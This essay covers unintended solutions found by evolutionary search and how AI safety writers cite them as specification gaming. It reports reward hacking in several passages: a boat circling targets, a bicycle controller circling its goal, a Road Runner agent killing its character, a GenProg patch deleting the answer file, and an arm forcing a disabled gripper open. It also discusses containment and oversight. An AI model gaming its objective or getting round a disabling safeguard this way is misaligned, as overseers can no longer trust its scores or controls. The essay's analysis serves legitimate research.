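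The main example is a robot in a maze. The usual fitness function rewards a robot for finishing close to the goal, measured in a straight line. In the hard version, a dead end lies very near the goal on the other side of a wall, and the real route first leads away from the goal. A robot stuck in the dead end might finish 10 cm from the goal, while one that has found the first part of the real route might finish 60 cm away. Selection then copies the stuck robot and discards the more promising one.

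Novelty search ignores the distance to the goal, except to recognise when a robot has arrived. It scores a robot by how far its final position is from those of other robots. If d₁ to dₖ are the distances to the k nearest final positions in the current population and an archive of earlier ones, then

novelty = (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₖ) / k

The first robot to enter the dead end gets a high score. As others join it, the distances between them shrink and so does the reward. Robots that end somewhere less crowded then have more offspring, and the population spreads through the maze until one robot reaches the goal.

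In the hard maze, novelty search succeeded in 39 of 40 runs and the objective-based search in 3 of 40. Both searches used the same kind of evolving network, so this is a much cleaner comparison than Jakobi's. Novelty search lost this advantage when Lehman and Stanley opened the maze to the outside. It rarely reached the goal because the robots could always find somewhere new by driving farther away.

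### Shortcuts that novelty search avoids and bugs it rewards

Novelty search can also help when a shortcut gives a quick gain but doesn't lead to the intended solution. In *How novelty search escapes the deceptive trap of learning to learn*, Risi, Stanley and colleagues (2009) studied networks that were supposed to learn during their lifetimes. They argue that fitness-based search tends to produce fixed habits instead, because these are an easier way to raise the score at first.

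Suppose a simulated animal visits a T-shaped maze 100 times. One arm gives a reward of 1 and the other 0.1, and the two swap places after 50 visits. An animal that always turns left collects 50 × 1 + 50 × 0.1 = 55. One that has begun to change arms, but only at random, also averages 55. Selection for fitness therefore doesn't favour this step towards learning. Novelty search can preserve it, because the animal behaves differently from one that always turns left.

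Novelty search gives an exploit little reward once it has become common, because another network that behaves the same way is no longer novel. This makes it harder for one exploit to fill the population, as can happen in an ordinary evolutionary search.

But novelty search rewards bugs that produce new behaviour. If a collision error throws simulated creatures across the floor and the algorithm compares where they land, each longer throw earns a high score. Tall creatures that fall over would also score well, since a taller one lands somewhere new. The algorithm also measures only the kind of difference the experimenter has chosen. In the maze, two robots that take different routes to the same spot count as identical.

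### A map of walking gaits for a damaged robot

Novelty search rewards any new behaviour, however well it performs. MAP-Elites, which Mouret and Clune introduced in 2015, searches for good performance within each type of behaviour. The experimenter first chooses some features of behaviour and divides their possible values into a grid of cells. The algorithm then randomly changes a copy of a solution from an occupied cell and tests it to determine its performance and which cell it belongs in. The new solution is stored in that cell if the cell is empty or holds a worse solution.

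Controllers therefore compete only with others in the same cell. A fast hopping gait cannot displace a slow crawling one, because they belong in different cells. An exploit that produces one type of behaviour can take over its own cell but not the whole collection.

An earlier method combined a similar idea with transferability. In *Evolving a Behavioral Repertoire for a Walking Robot*, Cully and Mouret (2016) evolved a collection of controllers for a six-legged robot, each taking it to a different place. With a few dozen short tests on the robot, the algorithm produced a collection that covered every point the robot could reach.

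In 2015, Cully, Clune, Tarapore and Mouret used MAP-Elites to help a six-legged robot recover from damage. They classified each gait by the share of time each foot spent on the ground, rounded to one of five levels from 0 to 100%, which gives 5⁶, or 15,625, possible patterns. In simulation, the algorithm found gaits for about 13,000 of these patterns and kept the fastest it found for each.

The simulator modelled only an undamaged robot, so these speeds would be wrong once a leg was missing. The robot used them as initial predictions. It tried the gait with the highest predicted speed, measured its actual speed, and adjusted the predictions for that gait and similar ones. If a gait that relied heavily on the broken leg failed, the predictions for neighbouring gaits in the grid also fell, and the robot next tried a gait from a different region. It stopped when a gait it had tried was nearly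 as fast as the best remaining prediction.

Cully and colleagues damaged the robot in five ways, including removing legs, and it usually found a working gait in under two minutes without diagnosing the damage. The method can work despite a large reality gap, since the real robot may be missing a leg that the simulated one has, but it relies on the map containing at least a few gaits that still work.

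### Walking on elbows

One cell in the grid was for gaits in which none of the robot's six feet ever touched the ground. The researchers thought such a gait was impossible, but Lehman and colleagues report that the algorithm found one. The simulated robot turned onto its back and walked on its elbows.

The grid recorded foot contact, and the researchers had assumed that a robot had to use its feet to walk, though the physics didn't require it. They collected varied gaits so that some would work on a damaged robot, and this one could be useful if the feet were damaged, so it seems fairer to call it a valid solution than an exploit. Whether it would work on a physical robot depends on how accurately the simulator modelled friction at the elbows, which its programmers had little reason to get right.

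An ordinary search for speed would probably never have found this gait, because many gaits that use the feet are faster. It survived because it had no competitor in its cell. MAP-Elites therefore gives researchers more unexpected results to inspect and stops any one of them from taking over the search.

### A gripper forced open

The other case involved a robot arm and a small box on a table. Lehman and colleagues report that the researchers used MAP-Elites to collect controllers that moved the box to as many different places as possible. With a working gripper, the arm could pick up the box and even throw it into a basket.

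The researchers then disabled the gripper so that the controller could no longer open or close it. They expected the arm to push the box around clumsily. Instead, some controllers struck the box at an angle that forced the gripper open, and it then closed around the box and held it. This let the arm carry the box almost as if the gripper had not been disabled.

Disabling the gripper evidently stopped the controller from commanding the fingers but did not stop an outside force from moving them. The controller's solution was excellent if the aim was to cope with a broken motor, but it would have been a serious failure of a safeguard if somebody had disabled the gripper to keep the arm from picking things up. To prevent that, an engineer has to lock the fingers mechanically. On a physical arm, repeated blows might also damage the gripper, and a score based only on the box's position would not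 reflect the damage.

### Correcting the simulator for a humanoid robot

Much current work on transferring controllers to robots uses reinforcement learning instead of evolution. Reinforcement learning adjusts a controller's parameters to increase its reward, rather than copying and mutating the best members of a population. The same reality gap arises, and one of the main remedies is to vary friction, mass and other properties of the simulator during training, much as Jakobi did. Engineers call this domain randomisation.

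*ASAP* (He, Gao, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) used reinforcement learning to teach a humanoid robot, the Unitree G1, athletic movements copied from videos of people. The researchers trained controllers in simulation and recorded how the physical robot moved when it ran them. They then trained a second network to adjust the commands inside the simulator until the simulated robot moved as the real one had. Finally, they trained the controllers further in the corrected simulator and ran them on the robot without the second network.

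The researchers report that their method followed the intended movements more closely than several alternatives, including domain randomisation. Like the transferability approach, the method learns from the difference between the simulator and the robot. But it uses that difference to correct the simulator, so the search does not have to avoid movements that the simulator originally got wrong. The correction depends on the recordings and may miss errors that appear only in very different movements.

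### Which failures each remedy leaves

None of these methods prevents every kind of unwanted solution. The table lists the fault each one addresses and a fault it can miss.

| Remedy | What it prevents | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Realistic noise | Reliance on exact, repeatable movements | Errors in the simulated physics |
| Randomising features between trials | Reliance on features the experimenter knows to be arbitrary | Features nobody has identified |
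| Selecting for predicted agreement with the robot | Behaviour that the simulator predicts badly, whatever the cause | Good behaviour that the simulator also predicts badly |
| Novelty search | Dead ends created by the objective | Bugs that produce new behaviour |
| MAP-Elites | Takeover by a single type of solution | An exploit that wins its own cell |

The first three methods address faulty simulators but not misspecified fitness functions. Sims's falling towers would pass all three, because real towers also fall. The transferability approach would score them highly on both speed and agreement between simulation and reality.

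Novelty search and MAP-Elites depend less on a single score, but the experimenter still has to choose what counts as a different behaviour.

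## Practitioners' testimony and how the stories were retold

Remedies such as realistic noise and repeated tests on a robot take time and money, so an engineer needs to know how often unwanted solutions arise in ordinary work. Most of the evidence comes from practitioners' accounts. Lehman and colleagues collected such accounts in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, released as a preprint in 2018 and published in the journal *Artificial Life* in 2020. They knew of no earlier collection. Many of the episodes described so far come from this paper, and its value as evidence depends on how the organisers gathered and chose the accounts.

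### An open call for anecdotes

The idea for the collection came from a suggestion Elizabeth Ostrowski made more than ten years earlier in the digital evolution laboratory at Michigan State University. The organisers, Joel Lehman, Jeff Clune and Dusan Misevic, sent a call for anecdotes to the field's mailing lists. They received over 90 submissions and selected about 30 for what they call a "greatest hits" collection. Anyone whose story they accepted became a co-author, an arrangement they borrowed from Tim Taylor, who had tried it on an earlier paper.

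After reading the stories, the organisers sorted them into four categories. The text presents them under 27 headings, some of which cover several cases.

| Category | Headings | What the stories have in common |
|---|---|---|
| Selection gone wild | 5 | The fitness function rewarded something the experimenter did not want |
| Unintended debugging | 6 | The solution relied on an unknown fault in software or hardware |
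| Exceeded expectations | 8 | The solution was valid, but better or stranger than the experimenter expected |
| Convergence with biology | 8 | The outcome resembled something in nature |

Contributors signed the paper, so a named person who took part in the work vouches for most of the stories, a clear improvement on stories passed around at conferences. The abstract describes the contents as first-hand accounts, but neither Thompson nor the Freiburg team behind the Q\*bert result is among the authors. Lehman and colleagues also call the collection fact-checked, but do not explain what they checked or how.

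### Many laboratories but no rate

A volunteer sample is enough to show that such events happened in many places. The stories come from universities and companies in several countries, span more than two decades, and involve simulated animals, physical robots, self-copying programs and ordinary software. They are not fully independent, since in at least eight of the 27 entries one of the three organisers co-wrote all or part of the work described. The remaining entries still cover a wide range of groups and methods.

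The same sample can't be used to estimate how often these events happen, because nobody knows how many experiments it was drawn from. The published collection could look the same whether one experiment in ten produced a surprise worth telling or only one in a thousand. If the field had run 100,000 experiments, the higher rate would mean that researchers sent in fewer than 1% of 10,000 stories, and the lower rate would mean that they sent in nearly all of 100.

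Lehman and colleagues conclude from the "diversity and abundance" of the examples that surprise is common. The examples are diverse, but we can't tell whether 90 submissions is a lot without a total to compare them with. The number of entries in each category doesn't show how common each kind of surprise is either. Lehman and colleagues believe the most common kind is a gap between what researchers meant to select for and what they actually selected for, yet this category has the fewest entries.

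Severity is just as hard to judge. A creature that gains 3% from a rounding error makes a poor anecdote, and its designer may never notice the error and so publish the inflated score. An exploit had to be noticeable, memorable and entertaining to reach the collection. The stories therefore probably understate how many exploits occur and exaggerate the size of a typical one.

Lehman and colleagues propose a survey to measure how often researchers are surprised. They concede that it would still rely on self-reports, and suggest that recording physiological signals while people work could supplement these, at considerable expense. A cheaper improvement would be to ask each researcher about their last five experiments instead of their most memorable ones, so that surprises could be counted as a fraction of all the experiments reported.

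### Why most cases went unpublished

When a bug spoils an experiment, the researcher usually fixes it and starts again. Lehman and colleagues give three reasons why the episode then goes unreported:

- Surprise is subjective, and many scientists think it has no place in a paper.
- The event often had nothing to do with the research question, or got in its way.
- By convention, authors report the final successful experiments as if they had run no others, and reviewers often punish those who depart from this.

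The third reason affects readers as well as the record. Krčah's conference slides, for example, do not include the towers and poles. A newcomer who copies a published method may therefore expect the first fitness function to work, and think they made a mistake when it fails. Lehman and colleagues advise such readers to adjust their expectations.

They exaggerate, however, when they write that the phenomenon is "nowhere to be found" in the academic literature. Sims described his falling creatures in 1994, Bird and Layzell published a paper on the evolved radio in 2002, and elsewhere in the collection they acknowledge that some cases were already in print.

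Early experiments with genetic programming produced a surprise that became a research topic of its own. The evolved programs kept growing until the search became extremely slow, and most of the added code did nothing. Researchers called this bloat, and eventually worked out that useless code protects a program's offspring. If a program has only 20 instructions, all of them working, a mutation to one random instruction always hits working code. With 80 useless instructions added, it does so only 20% of the time. Since most changes to working code are harmful, the longer program has more offspring that perform as well as it does.

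Surprises that recur are probably more likely to be published than those that happen once. Bloat appeared in run after run and wasted researchers' computing time, so they had a reason to study it. They had no such reason to study a one-off bug that took an afternoon to fix.

### Using evolution to find faults

Some practitioners decided that the exploits were useful in themselves. Mansanne, Schoenauer and colleagues argued this in a 1999 paper, *Evolutionary Algorithms as Fitness Function Debuggers*. According to Lehman and colleagues, the team wanted to infer the structure of underground rock from the echoes of controlled explosions. They scored each proposed structure by a standard geological criterion, based on how well the waves lined up. The team was delighted when the algorithm found structures with very high scores.

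An expert then looked at the structures, saw chaotic piles of many-sided rocks, and concluded that they "cannot be thought as a solution by anyone" with any experience of seismic data. The criterion was presumably adequate as long as geologists applied it to structures they already considered plausible. The algorithm started without their knowledge of what was plausible, so its results exposed a condition that the experts had always applied but never written down.

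The overflow in his carrier-brake experiment led Feldt to propose using evolution to search for bugs and unusual behaviour in software, and to refine an engineer's knowledge of the requirements early in a project. For example, an engineer could evolve rough controllers against a draft specification. If the winner stopped the aircraft in a series of violent jerks, the engineer would learn, before anyone had written the real program, that the specification needed a limit on jerking. Later reviewers counted Feldt's papers among the important early works of search-based software engineering, which applies optimisation algorithms to problems in software development.

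An evolutionary search can help with debugging, but it finds only faults that raise the score, so it will not reveal an error that makes good designs look bad. Someone also has to recognise that the winning solution is absurd, and the seismic team needed an expert to do so.

### Advice from the 2020 collection

Lehman and colleagues advise practitioners to trust their fitness functions less and to expect a series of failures and repairs. The cases support the second point: Krčah's second measure failed as the first had, Ofria needed two attempts after his original test, and Punch's physicists gave up after their results broke another physical law. Experience helps, according to the collection, but even seasoned researchers get comical results when they first try a new simulation.

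They also recommend an adversarial mindset, which means examining each harmless-looking design decision for ways a candidate could exploit it. Ofria's fixed test inputs and Ellefsen's strict alternation of food and poison were such decisions. The advice is sound but hard to follow completely, because Sims and Feldt could not list faults they did not know about.

The most practical recommendation is to look regularly at what the simulated solutions do, not only at their scores. A glance at the animation was enough to expose Krčah's pole creatures. Circuits and programs have no animation to watch, and Thompson could see a flawless output on his oscilloscope without learning how the circuit produced it. Engineers need to check circuits and programs with a second test that was not used to select them.

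Derek Linden evolved antennas at JEM Engineering in Maryland. According to Salon's *When machines breed* (2004), he and his colleagues ran the best designs through a second, more accurate simulator, then built and tested the promising ones. An antenna that exploited a flaw in the first simulator would still have to perform well in the second and in physical tests.

Biologists who breed proteins or nucleic acids for practical purposes have reached a similar conclusion. Their first rule, which Lehman and colleagues cite, is "you get what you select for". Testing for exactly the desired property is often slow, so experimenters use a quicker substitute test and sometimes end up with a molecule that passes only that test.

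### Circuits that nobody understands

Engineers disagreed about whether to use an evolved device they could not explain. *Creatures from primordial silicon* (Davidson, 1997), an article in New Scientist, collected several opinions. Peter Thomson of Napier University in Edinburgh, who evolved digital circuits, expected engineers in industry to distrust such devices. Inman Harvey asked who would guarantee an evolved part in an engine or a medical instrument, and who could be sued if it failed.

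Pierre Marchal, of the Swiss Centre for Electronics and Microtechnology, saw no special problem. He argued that nobody tests every possibility in an ordinary microprocessor either, and that the bug in Intel's Pentium chip came to light only a year after the first chip was made. If an evolved circuit failed, the engineer could add a condition to the fitness test and evolve a better one. Harvey and Marchal agreed that thorough testing under all likely conditions would be enough, whatever happened inside the chip.

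Marchal's comparison with the Pentium is fair up to a point, but evolution produces a circuit by trying thousands of random variants and keeping whatever passes the tests, which is not how the Pentium was designed. If the engineer adds each newly discovered failure to the fitness test and then certifies the circuit with the same test, a pass means much less than it would for a circuit designed independently of that test. Layzell's radios passed a 2-millisecond test but would have failed if it had lasted a second.

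Jason Lohn, who led a NASA group working on evolved hardware, told Salon that some engineers wanted a box that did the job and did not care what was inside, while others needed to understand the contents. He said his group could not really help the second kind. His team's antenna for a NASA satellite looked like a mangled paper clip and took ten hours to evolve on 35 computers. Not understanding an antenna is a modest risk when its builders can measure its signal directly, but the risk would be greater with an engine controller that meets conditions nobody has tested.

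### Creativity or ordinary error

Practitioners also disagreed about how to interpret the surprises. Lehman and colleagues regard them as evidence that evolution is creative, meaning that it produces things that are both original and effective. The best support comes from results that needed no repair. In the 1990s, professional designers told Peter Bentley that a computer could not invent even a table. He wrote fitness functions that checked, among other things, whether a design had a flat top, stood upright under a load and was light enough to carry. Starting from random shapes, his system produced several working designs, including one with the usual four legs and another with a weight inside its flat base. Somebody built one of the tables, and it was still in use nearly two decades later.

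Other examples depend more on human judgement. Bentley also helped evolve eight-bar samples of dance music that were successful in clubs, but a musician chose which samples to combine, and professional production followed. Clune and colleagues entered evolved images in a student exhibition at the University of Wyoming, where their piece won an award. The exhibition accepted 35.5% of submissions and gave awards to 21.3%, so the award was respectable but not extraordinary.

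Aevol, the system in which genes for secretion survived by overlapping with essential ones, is a more persuasive example of scientific value. Its developers, Carole Knibbe and Guillaume Beslon, had built it to study the order of genes, without much success. Knibbe noticed that genomes, including their non-coding parts, grew or shrank depending on the mutation rate. She thought this trivial until Laurent Duret, a colleague she met in a corridor, told her it was a scoop. Biologists already knew that microbes with larger genomes have lower mutation rates, but no model had predicted the effect on non-coding parts. The finding led to a new mathematical model of how genomes evolve. Nobody had written this result into Aevol, which is good evidence that such systems can reveal more than their designers' assumptions.

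The opposite view is that most of these stories record ordinary mistakes. The magazine website Improbable Research put this view in a headline, *Artificial Life Breeds Surprising Duh Moments for Its Programmers*. In nearly every exploit, somebody eventually traced the behaviour to a particular line of code or a missing condition, and it disappeared once they had corrected the fault. Any search that was persistent enough might have found the same gap. Kali, which could only remove functionality, matched GenProg's record on the same bugs without evolving anything. On this view, calling an exploit "creative" reflects only how little the experimenter knew about the fault.

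Punch's team and the physicists saw the same event differently. The physicists asked, "Why did your genetic algorithm violate the laws of physics?" The team replied by asking why the physics model had not caught the case.

Much of the disagreement is about what "effective" means. Sims's falling tower was effective by the formula but useless to Sims, so whether it counts as creative depends on which standard applies. Bentley's table met both standards. Calling a result creative is therefore uncontroversial only when it satisfies both the formula and the designer, and in those cases there is no unwanted result to attribute to engineering error.

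Some results fit both views. One of Krčah's swimmers had a small fin on its back that seemed carefully placed but did nothing. The fin could be described as a vestigial organ, as a biologist would see it, or as the result of a missing delete operation, as a programmer would. Krčah's program could never delete a body part, so when a large block from early in the creature's ancestry began to get in the way, successive mutations shrank it to the minimum size and moved it to where it did least harm.

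The researchers who worked on the circuits made more modest claims than their admirers did. Layzell told Salon that he regarded the evolved radio with "a mixture of respect and humor", as one might regard a child's original answer to a common problem. Bird called it an "intuition pump", the philosopher Daniel Dennett's phrase for a vivid example that guides thinking. Thompson had a pub lunch with Taubes, a reporter writing for Discover magazine who wanted to discuss machine consciousness, and insisted that his work had no bearing on the subject. Taubes's article, *Evolving A Conscious Machine*, is one of several that retold the story of the tone circuit.

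### Five accounts of the tone circuit

Lehman and colleagues wanted to write the stories down because oral tradition is prone to error. Comparing later accounts of Thompson's circuit with his 1996 paper shows how much a story can change even in print.

| Account | Cells that mattered | Effect of disabling the unconnected cells | Cause of their influence | Dependence on place and temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
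| Thompson, 1996 | 32, some of them unconnected | Usually small, severe for one cell | Power-supply wiring or electromagnetic coupling, as possibilities | Lost 7% in another region of the chip; perfect over 10°C, with brief errors beyond that |
| Davidson, 1997 | 32, plus five unconnected | Circuit stopped working | Possibly capacitance or electromagnetic inductance | Unreliable in another region; worked only over 10°C |
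| Taubes | At most 32, some of them unconnected | Performance changed | Electromagnetic coupling "most likely" | Failed on another chip, or after a change of a few degrees |
| Lehman and colleagues, 2020 | Not given | Performance got worse | Electromagnetic coupling | Worked only at the laboratory's temperature; exploited quirks of one chip |

Retellings reported the number of cells fairly accurately. A short digest in Science Frontiers (1998) also gives 32, including the unconnected cells. Davidson is the exception, because he adds five unconnected cells to the 32, which raises the total to 37. Thompson's text does not say how many of the 32 were unconnected, so Davidson may have learned the number five from Thompson himself or from the circuit diagram, and then added it to a total that already included those cells.

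Later accounts stated the cause with more certainty. Thompson offered two possible mechanisms, and Science Frontiers qualified its explanation with "perhaps". Taubes ranked electromagnetic coupling first but also mentioned the power supply and the silicon underneath the circuit. The 2020 collection states that evolution had learned to use "some type of subtle electromagnetic coupling" and mentions no alternative. No experiment had established this in the meantime, and the 1999 analysis had not identified the physical effect.

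The collection also makes the discovery more dramatic. In its version, Thompson disabled the disconnected parts, assuming they did nothing, and was surprised when performance dropped. His paper instead describes a systematic, automated search for the cells that mattered.

The account of the circuit's dependence on one chip changed the most in retelling. In 1996 Thompson asked whether the circuit would still work on a second chip of the same type, but the test he reported used another region of the same chip. Davidson described that test correctly and added that another member of the population did work in that region. Taubes turned the result into a general rule that a circuit evolved on one chip would not work on another. He was writing about all of Thompson's evolved circuits and may have heard about later tests, so the rule could be true of some of them. It is too strong for the tone circuit,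 whose performance declined on a second chip but did not vanish. His claim about temperature contradicts the 1996 measurements.

Claims about the circuit's efficiency also grew as the story was retold. Thompson thought it reasonable to claim that a human designer would need significantly more silicon, but warned that such claims are "always open to attack from genius designers". Davidson wrote that the circuit had fewer than a tenth of the components a designer would have used. Taubes's article gives a factor of 10 to 100, unless the designer had a clock, and attributes the estimate to Thompson himself. A scientist may therefore be less cautious when talking to a reporter. None of these accounts mentions a hand-designed circuit built under the same restrictions, which would have settled the question.

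Reporters sometimes preserved details that the papers left out. According to Taubes, some of Thompson's circuits came to depend on the activity of the computer that ran the algorithm, and one failed at a public demonstration after he slightly changed the program. Thompson's 1996 paper contains nothing about this. Layzell's radios make the story believable, but Taubes gives no measurements.

The story of Layzell's radios also changed in the retelling. Bird and Layzell reported several circuits that amplified outside signals, but Salon described a single circuit that had "cheated". This makes a better story but leaves out that more than one circuit exploited the same loophole, which is more useful to anyone designing a test.

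Readers can correct these versions using the original papers, but many stories in the collection have no such paper. For the 1997 tic-tac-toe player, Lehman and colleagues cite earlier work on its method but no contemporary report of the competition, so any change in the story over twenty years of retelling would be very hard to detect.

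## How AI safety researchers used these episodes

Most reporters treated the tone circuit and the evolved radio as curiosities, but people worried about advanced AI cited them as warnings. Their field, now called AI safety, is the study of how to build AI systems that do what their designers intend. Writers in the field have used evolved circuits, creatures and programs to argue that a powerful search will often meet an objective in a way its designer did not foresee.

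### From forum comments to a public list

Around 2010, participants in online discussions of AI risk were already citing Thompson's tone circuit. One used it to argue that a powerful optimiser exploits every possible shortcut, which makes its solutions hard to predict. Another remembered the circuit as a radio, looked it up, and wrongly corrected this to a voice-recognition circuit. The passage this writer quoted as evidence repeated Davidson's errors about the unconnected cells.

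The philosopher Nick Bostrom brought the evolved radio to a much larger audience in *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about machines far more intelligent than people. *Superintelligence Now!*, an article in the magazine How We Get To Next, calls his mention of it a passing reference. According to *Nick Bostrom*, an archived Wikipedia article, Bostrom noted that existing programs had found hardware solutions that looked unworkable but functioned, "like MacGyver", the television hero who improvises devices from whatever is at hand. This made him doubt that anyone could reliably isolate a superintelligence.

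*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues, is about a nearer danger, accidents in machine learning. It cites the radio as an example of a formally correct but unexpected solution. That year, Amodei and Jack Clark also published their own case from reinforcement learning, in which a program steering a boat in a racing game kept circling to hit the same targets instead of finishing the race.

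Lehman and colleagues released their collection of anecdotes as a preprint in March 2018. A few weeks later, Victoria Krakovna, a safety researcher at DeepMind, published *Specification gaming examples in AI*, a post that introduced a master list of cases. She limited the list to clear hacks and left out solutions that were merely poor. A copy of the post on Longterm Wiki shows that she linked to the preprint as one of several existing lists.

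DeepMind (2020) later presented the collection to general readers, comparing specification gaming to King Midas's wish and to a student who copies homework answers. The article calls such behaviours common and reports around 60 examples, but neither that number nor Lehman and colleagues' 90 submissions can show how common the behaviour is.

### What the list contains

*Specification Gaming Examples*, an undated copy of Krakovna's list, has 62 entries, the newest from 2021. Judging by their descriptions, 25 of the entries (40%) involve evolutionary systems. Fourteen of those 25 cite the 2018 collection, either as the original source or as the place where somebody found the example. Because more than half of the list's evolutionary cases come from the same volunteer sample, the list does not independently confirm the collection.

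The others include some unfamiliar cases. In a simulated world that Larry Yaeger described in 1994, staying alive used energy but giving birth did not. One species became sedentary, mating and eating its offspring. Each birth created energy from nothing, much as Sims's collision bug had. In a strategy game from 2008, programs that lost were more likely to be eliminated, and several evolved ways to crash the game.

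The quality of the evidence varies a lot. One entry describes an evolved image classifier that got the correct labels from where the images were stored on the hard drive. That entry cites a comment on a web forum, whereas the entry on the evolved radio cites a conference paper. Anyone who uses the list as data should check the original sources first.

### Parallel discovery in reinforcement learning

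Most of the remaining 37 entries come from reinforcement learning, and three of them are from 2004 or earlier, long before AI safety became a research field. In 1998, a program learning to ride a simulated bicycle received rewards for staying upright and for getting closer to a goal, but no penalty for moving away. It learned to circle the goal. Suppose each lap brings the bicycle 10 metres closer and then 10 metres farther away, and the program earns one point per metre of progress. Riding straight to a goal 100 metres away earns 100 points once, while circling earns 10 points per lap for as long as the trial lasts. If the program also lost one point for each metre it moved away, the points from each lap would add up to zero.

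In 1999, a football robot rewarded for touching the ball learned to vibrate against it. In 2004, a line-following robot learned to back up along a straight stretch by alternating left and right turns, instead of following the line around a bend. The researchers encountered the problem in their own experiments, and nothing in the list suggests that they learned about it from evolutionary robotics.

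The two fields have run into several of the same faults:

| Fault | Evolved solution | Solution found by a learning system |
|---|---|---|
| The measure follows the height of one part | Krčah's pole creature turned over, so its foot swung into the air | A robot arm flipped a toy block over because its reward depended on the height of the block's bottom face |
| A tall body can cover distance by falling | Sims's towers fell over | A program that could change its own body grew very long legs and fell towards the goal |
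| A number overflows | Feldt's brake programs produced forces that the simulator recorded as zero | A simulated running animal pursued maximum speed until an overflow occurred |
| The model of the world is inaccurate in places | Sims's swimmers twitched to gain speed | Planning programs chose routes through the worst-modelled parts of their environment |

These pairs are better evidence of a general problem than the length of the list is, because they involve different search methods and different research groups. They don't show that one field learned from the other. The documented influence of evolutionary robotics on AI safety consists mainly of examples that safety writers cited and reused.

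### Lehman's five research problems

Joel Lehman, who had helped organise the collection, also applied ideas from AI safety to evolutionary computation. In *Evolutionary Computation and AI Safety* (2019), he took the five problems from *Concrete Problems* and asked how each would arise if evolution had produced the controller. He kept the office-cleaning robot that Amodei and colleagues had used as their running example.

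| Problem | How it could arise | A direction Lehman suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Negative side effects | The robot knocks over a vase on its way to a mess | Penalise changes to the surroundings, or have people help choose which candidates reproduce |
| Reward hacking | It earns points for each mess it cleans, so it makes new ones | Use human judgement or demonstrations instead of a fixed formula |
| Scalable oversight | It hides dirt under a rug because its supervisor only glances at the room | Learn a cheap estimate of the true score and save expensive tests for selected candidates |
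| Safe exploration | It has to break a vase before it can learn not to | Build test mazes with deep holes and fragile objects, and make mutations less disruptive |
| Distributional shift | It enters an office unlike any it met in training | Change the environments during evolution and count catastrophic failures |

Lehman points out that evolutionary robotics researchers usually avoid these problems by how they set up their experiments. A typical simulated arena contains only walls and the objects needed for the task, so the robot can't damage anything valuable. Tests on physical robots are often single demonstrations under close supervision. The lack of serious accidents in this field is therefore poor evidence that an evolved controller would be safe in a busy office.

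Even a perfect fitness function does not solve safe exploration, because it penalizes a controller only after the damage is done. A mutation of a safe controller may also be unsafe. The Khepera corridor experiment tested 80 candidates in each of 100 generations, or 8,000 in all. If one candidate in 1,000 did something catastrophic, a run of that size would produce about eight catastrophes, even if it ended with a safe controller.

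Lehman mentions a remedy from William Saunders and colleagues, who trained a program on human interventions so that it could block unsafe actions. Krakovna's list includes an exploit from the same study, in which a program playing the game Road Runner killed its character at the end of the first level to avoid losing on the second. So human oversight can also leave loopholes, at least in the part of the task it doesn't cover.

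Lehman compares the problem of scalable oversight to the reality gap, because a quick measure relates to the true one much as a simulation relates to the world. Methods that predict which controllers will transfer to a robot might therefore also help an experimenter predict where a quick measure will be wrong. For the cleaning robot, an engineer could inspect a few rooms thoroughly, learn which behaviours make a quick glance misleading, and select against them.

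He also suggests using evolution to test other AI systems. Anh Nguyen and colleagues had evolved a varied set of images that a neural network confidently misidentified. Heather Goldsby and Betty Cheng had used novelty search to probe hidden behaviour in a robot's navigation system and in a controller for car door locks. This approach is close to Feldt's proposal for software testing and makes use of evolution's tendency to find loopholes.

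More speculatively, Lehman suggests that nature has in some sense solved several of these problems, for instance through curiosity and fear, which together let animals explore without too much danger. These instincts may be worth copying, but the process that produced them was far from safe, because natural selection arrived at them through the deaths of a vast number of animals.

He leaves open whether the safety research then popular in machine learning applies to open-ended evolution. Much of that research is about giving a system the right objective. A world like Tierra has no stated objective to correct, so an experimenter could only change the rules and see what evolved.

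### Accounts of the evolved radio

Bird and Layzell reported that half of the 20 runs produced true oscillators. The radios gave only weak, unstable signals but got high scores because the test was short.

How We Get To Next gives a different account, in which a single creation settles on a reliable sine wave more or less indistinguishable from the output of an engineer's oscillator, and the mystery is where the wave comes from. The article says selection favoured outputs close to a regular pulse but leaves out the reward for amplitude, so readers don't learn that Layzell deliberately added the term the radios exploited.

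The single-sentence entry in *Specification Gaming Examples* describes an algorithm that was supposed to make an oscillator but made a radio instead, which suggests that the whole experiment failed. The Wikipedia summary of Bostrom's argument errs the other way by referring to solutions that functioned, although the radios worked as amplifiers but were useless as oscillators.

These errors matter more for some conclusions than for others. The original experiment is better evidence than the retellings that a search can exploit a measure, since the radios got high scores for poor work. The radio is much weaker evidence that people can't isolate a powerful AI system. Bird and Layzell list three conditions that allowed the new sensor to arise: evolution tested the device in a real environment, its components had no fixed roles, and they responded to a wide range of physical influences.

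An ordinary computer doesn't normally meet the last two conditions, because it has a clock and fixed logic levels. The GenProg candidate that deleted the file of correct answers is the more useful warning for anyone who wants to contain software. It used a permission its developers had given it and needed no unusual physics.

The magazine article also suggests that attempts to contain sufficiently intelligent machines will inevitably fail. The radio experiment can't support that claim because nobody had tried to shield the circuit from radio signals, so there was no barrier to test.

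Bird and Layzell saw the radio as a kind of success. They compared evolution to a tinkerer, who uses whatever is available and adapts old parts to new purposes, unlike an engineer, who insulates each part of a system to prevent side effects. They wanted to know how devices could acquire new senses, while safety writers saw the same ability to find an unplanned input as a danger.

### From unintended solutions to AI risk

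The general argument that writers build on these episodes has four steps:

1. A search keeps whatever scores well on a measure, whether or not the designer would approve of it.
2. The measure and the designer's wishes nearly always diverge somewhere.
3. A stronger search reaches more of the places where they diverge.
4. AI systems that are better at raising their scores will therefore find more unintended solutions, some of which may do serious harm.

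The evolutionary record strongly supports the first two steps but is less clear on the third, because many of the best-known exploits needed little searching. Sims's falling towers were easier to find than a walking creature, and Kali found plausible patches just by deleting code. In such cases, a stronger search might find a solution of the intended kind that is better than the exploit.

A simple model shows what the third step depends on. Suppose each candidate has a true value V and a measuring error E, both normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The search picks the candidate with the highest V + E. On average, half the winner's score is then error:

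| Candidates tested | Average score of the winner | Average true value of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 |
| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 |

The stronger search's winner has a score further above its true value, but it is still the better candidate. Now suppose that one candidate in 1,000 triggers a bug that gives it an unbeatable score and no true value. A search through 100 candidates has a 9.5% chance of finding the bug, so the average true value of its winner falls only to about 1.6. A search through 10,000 candidates is almost certain to find it, so the average drops to nearly zero.

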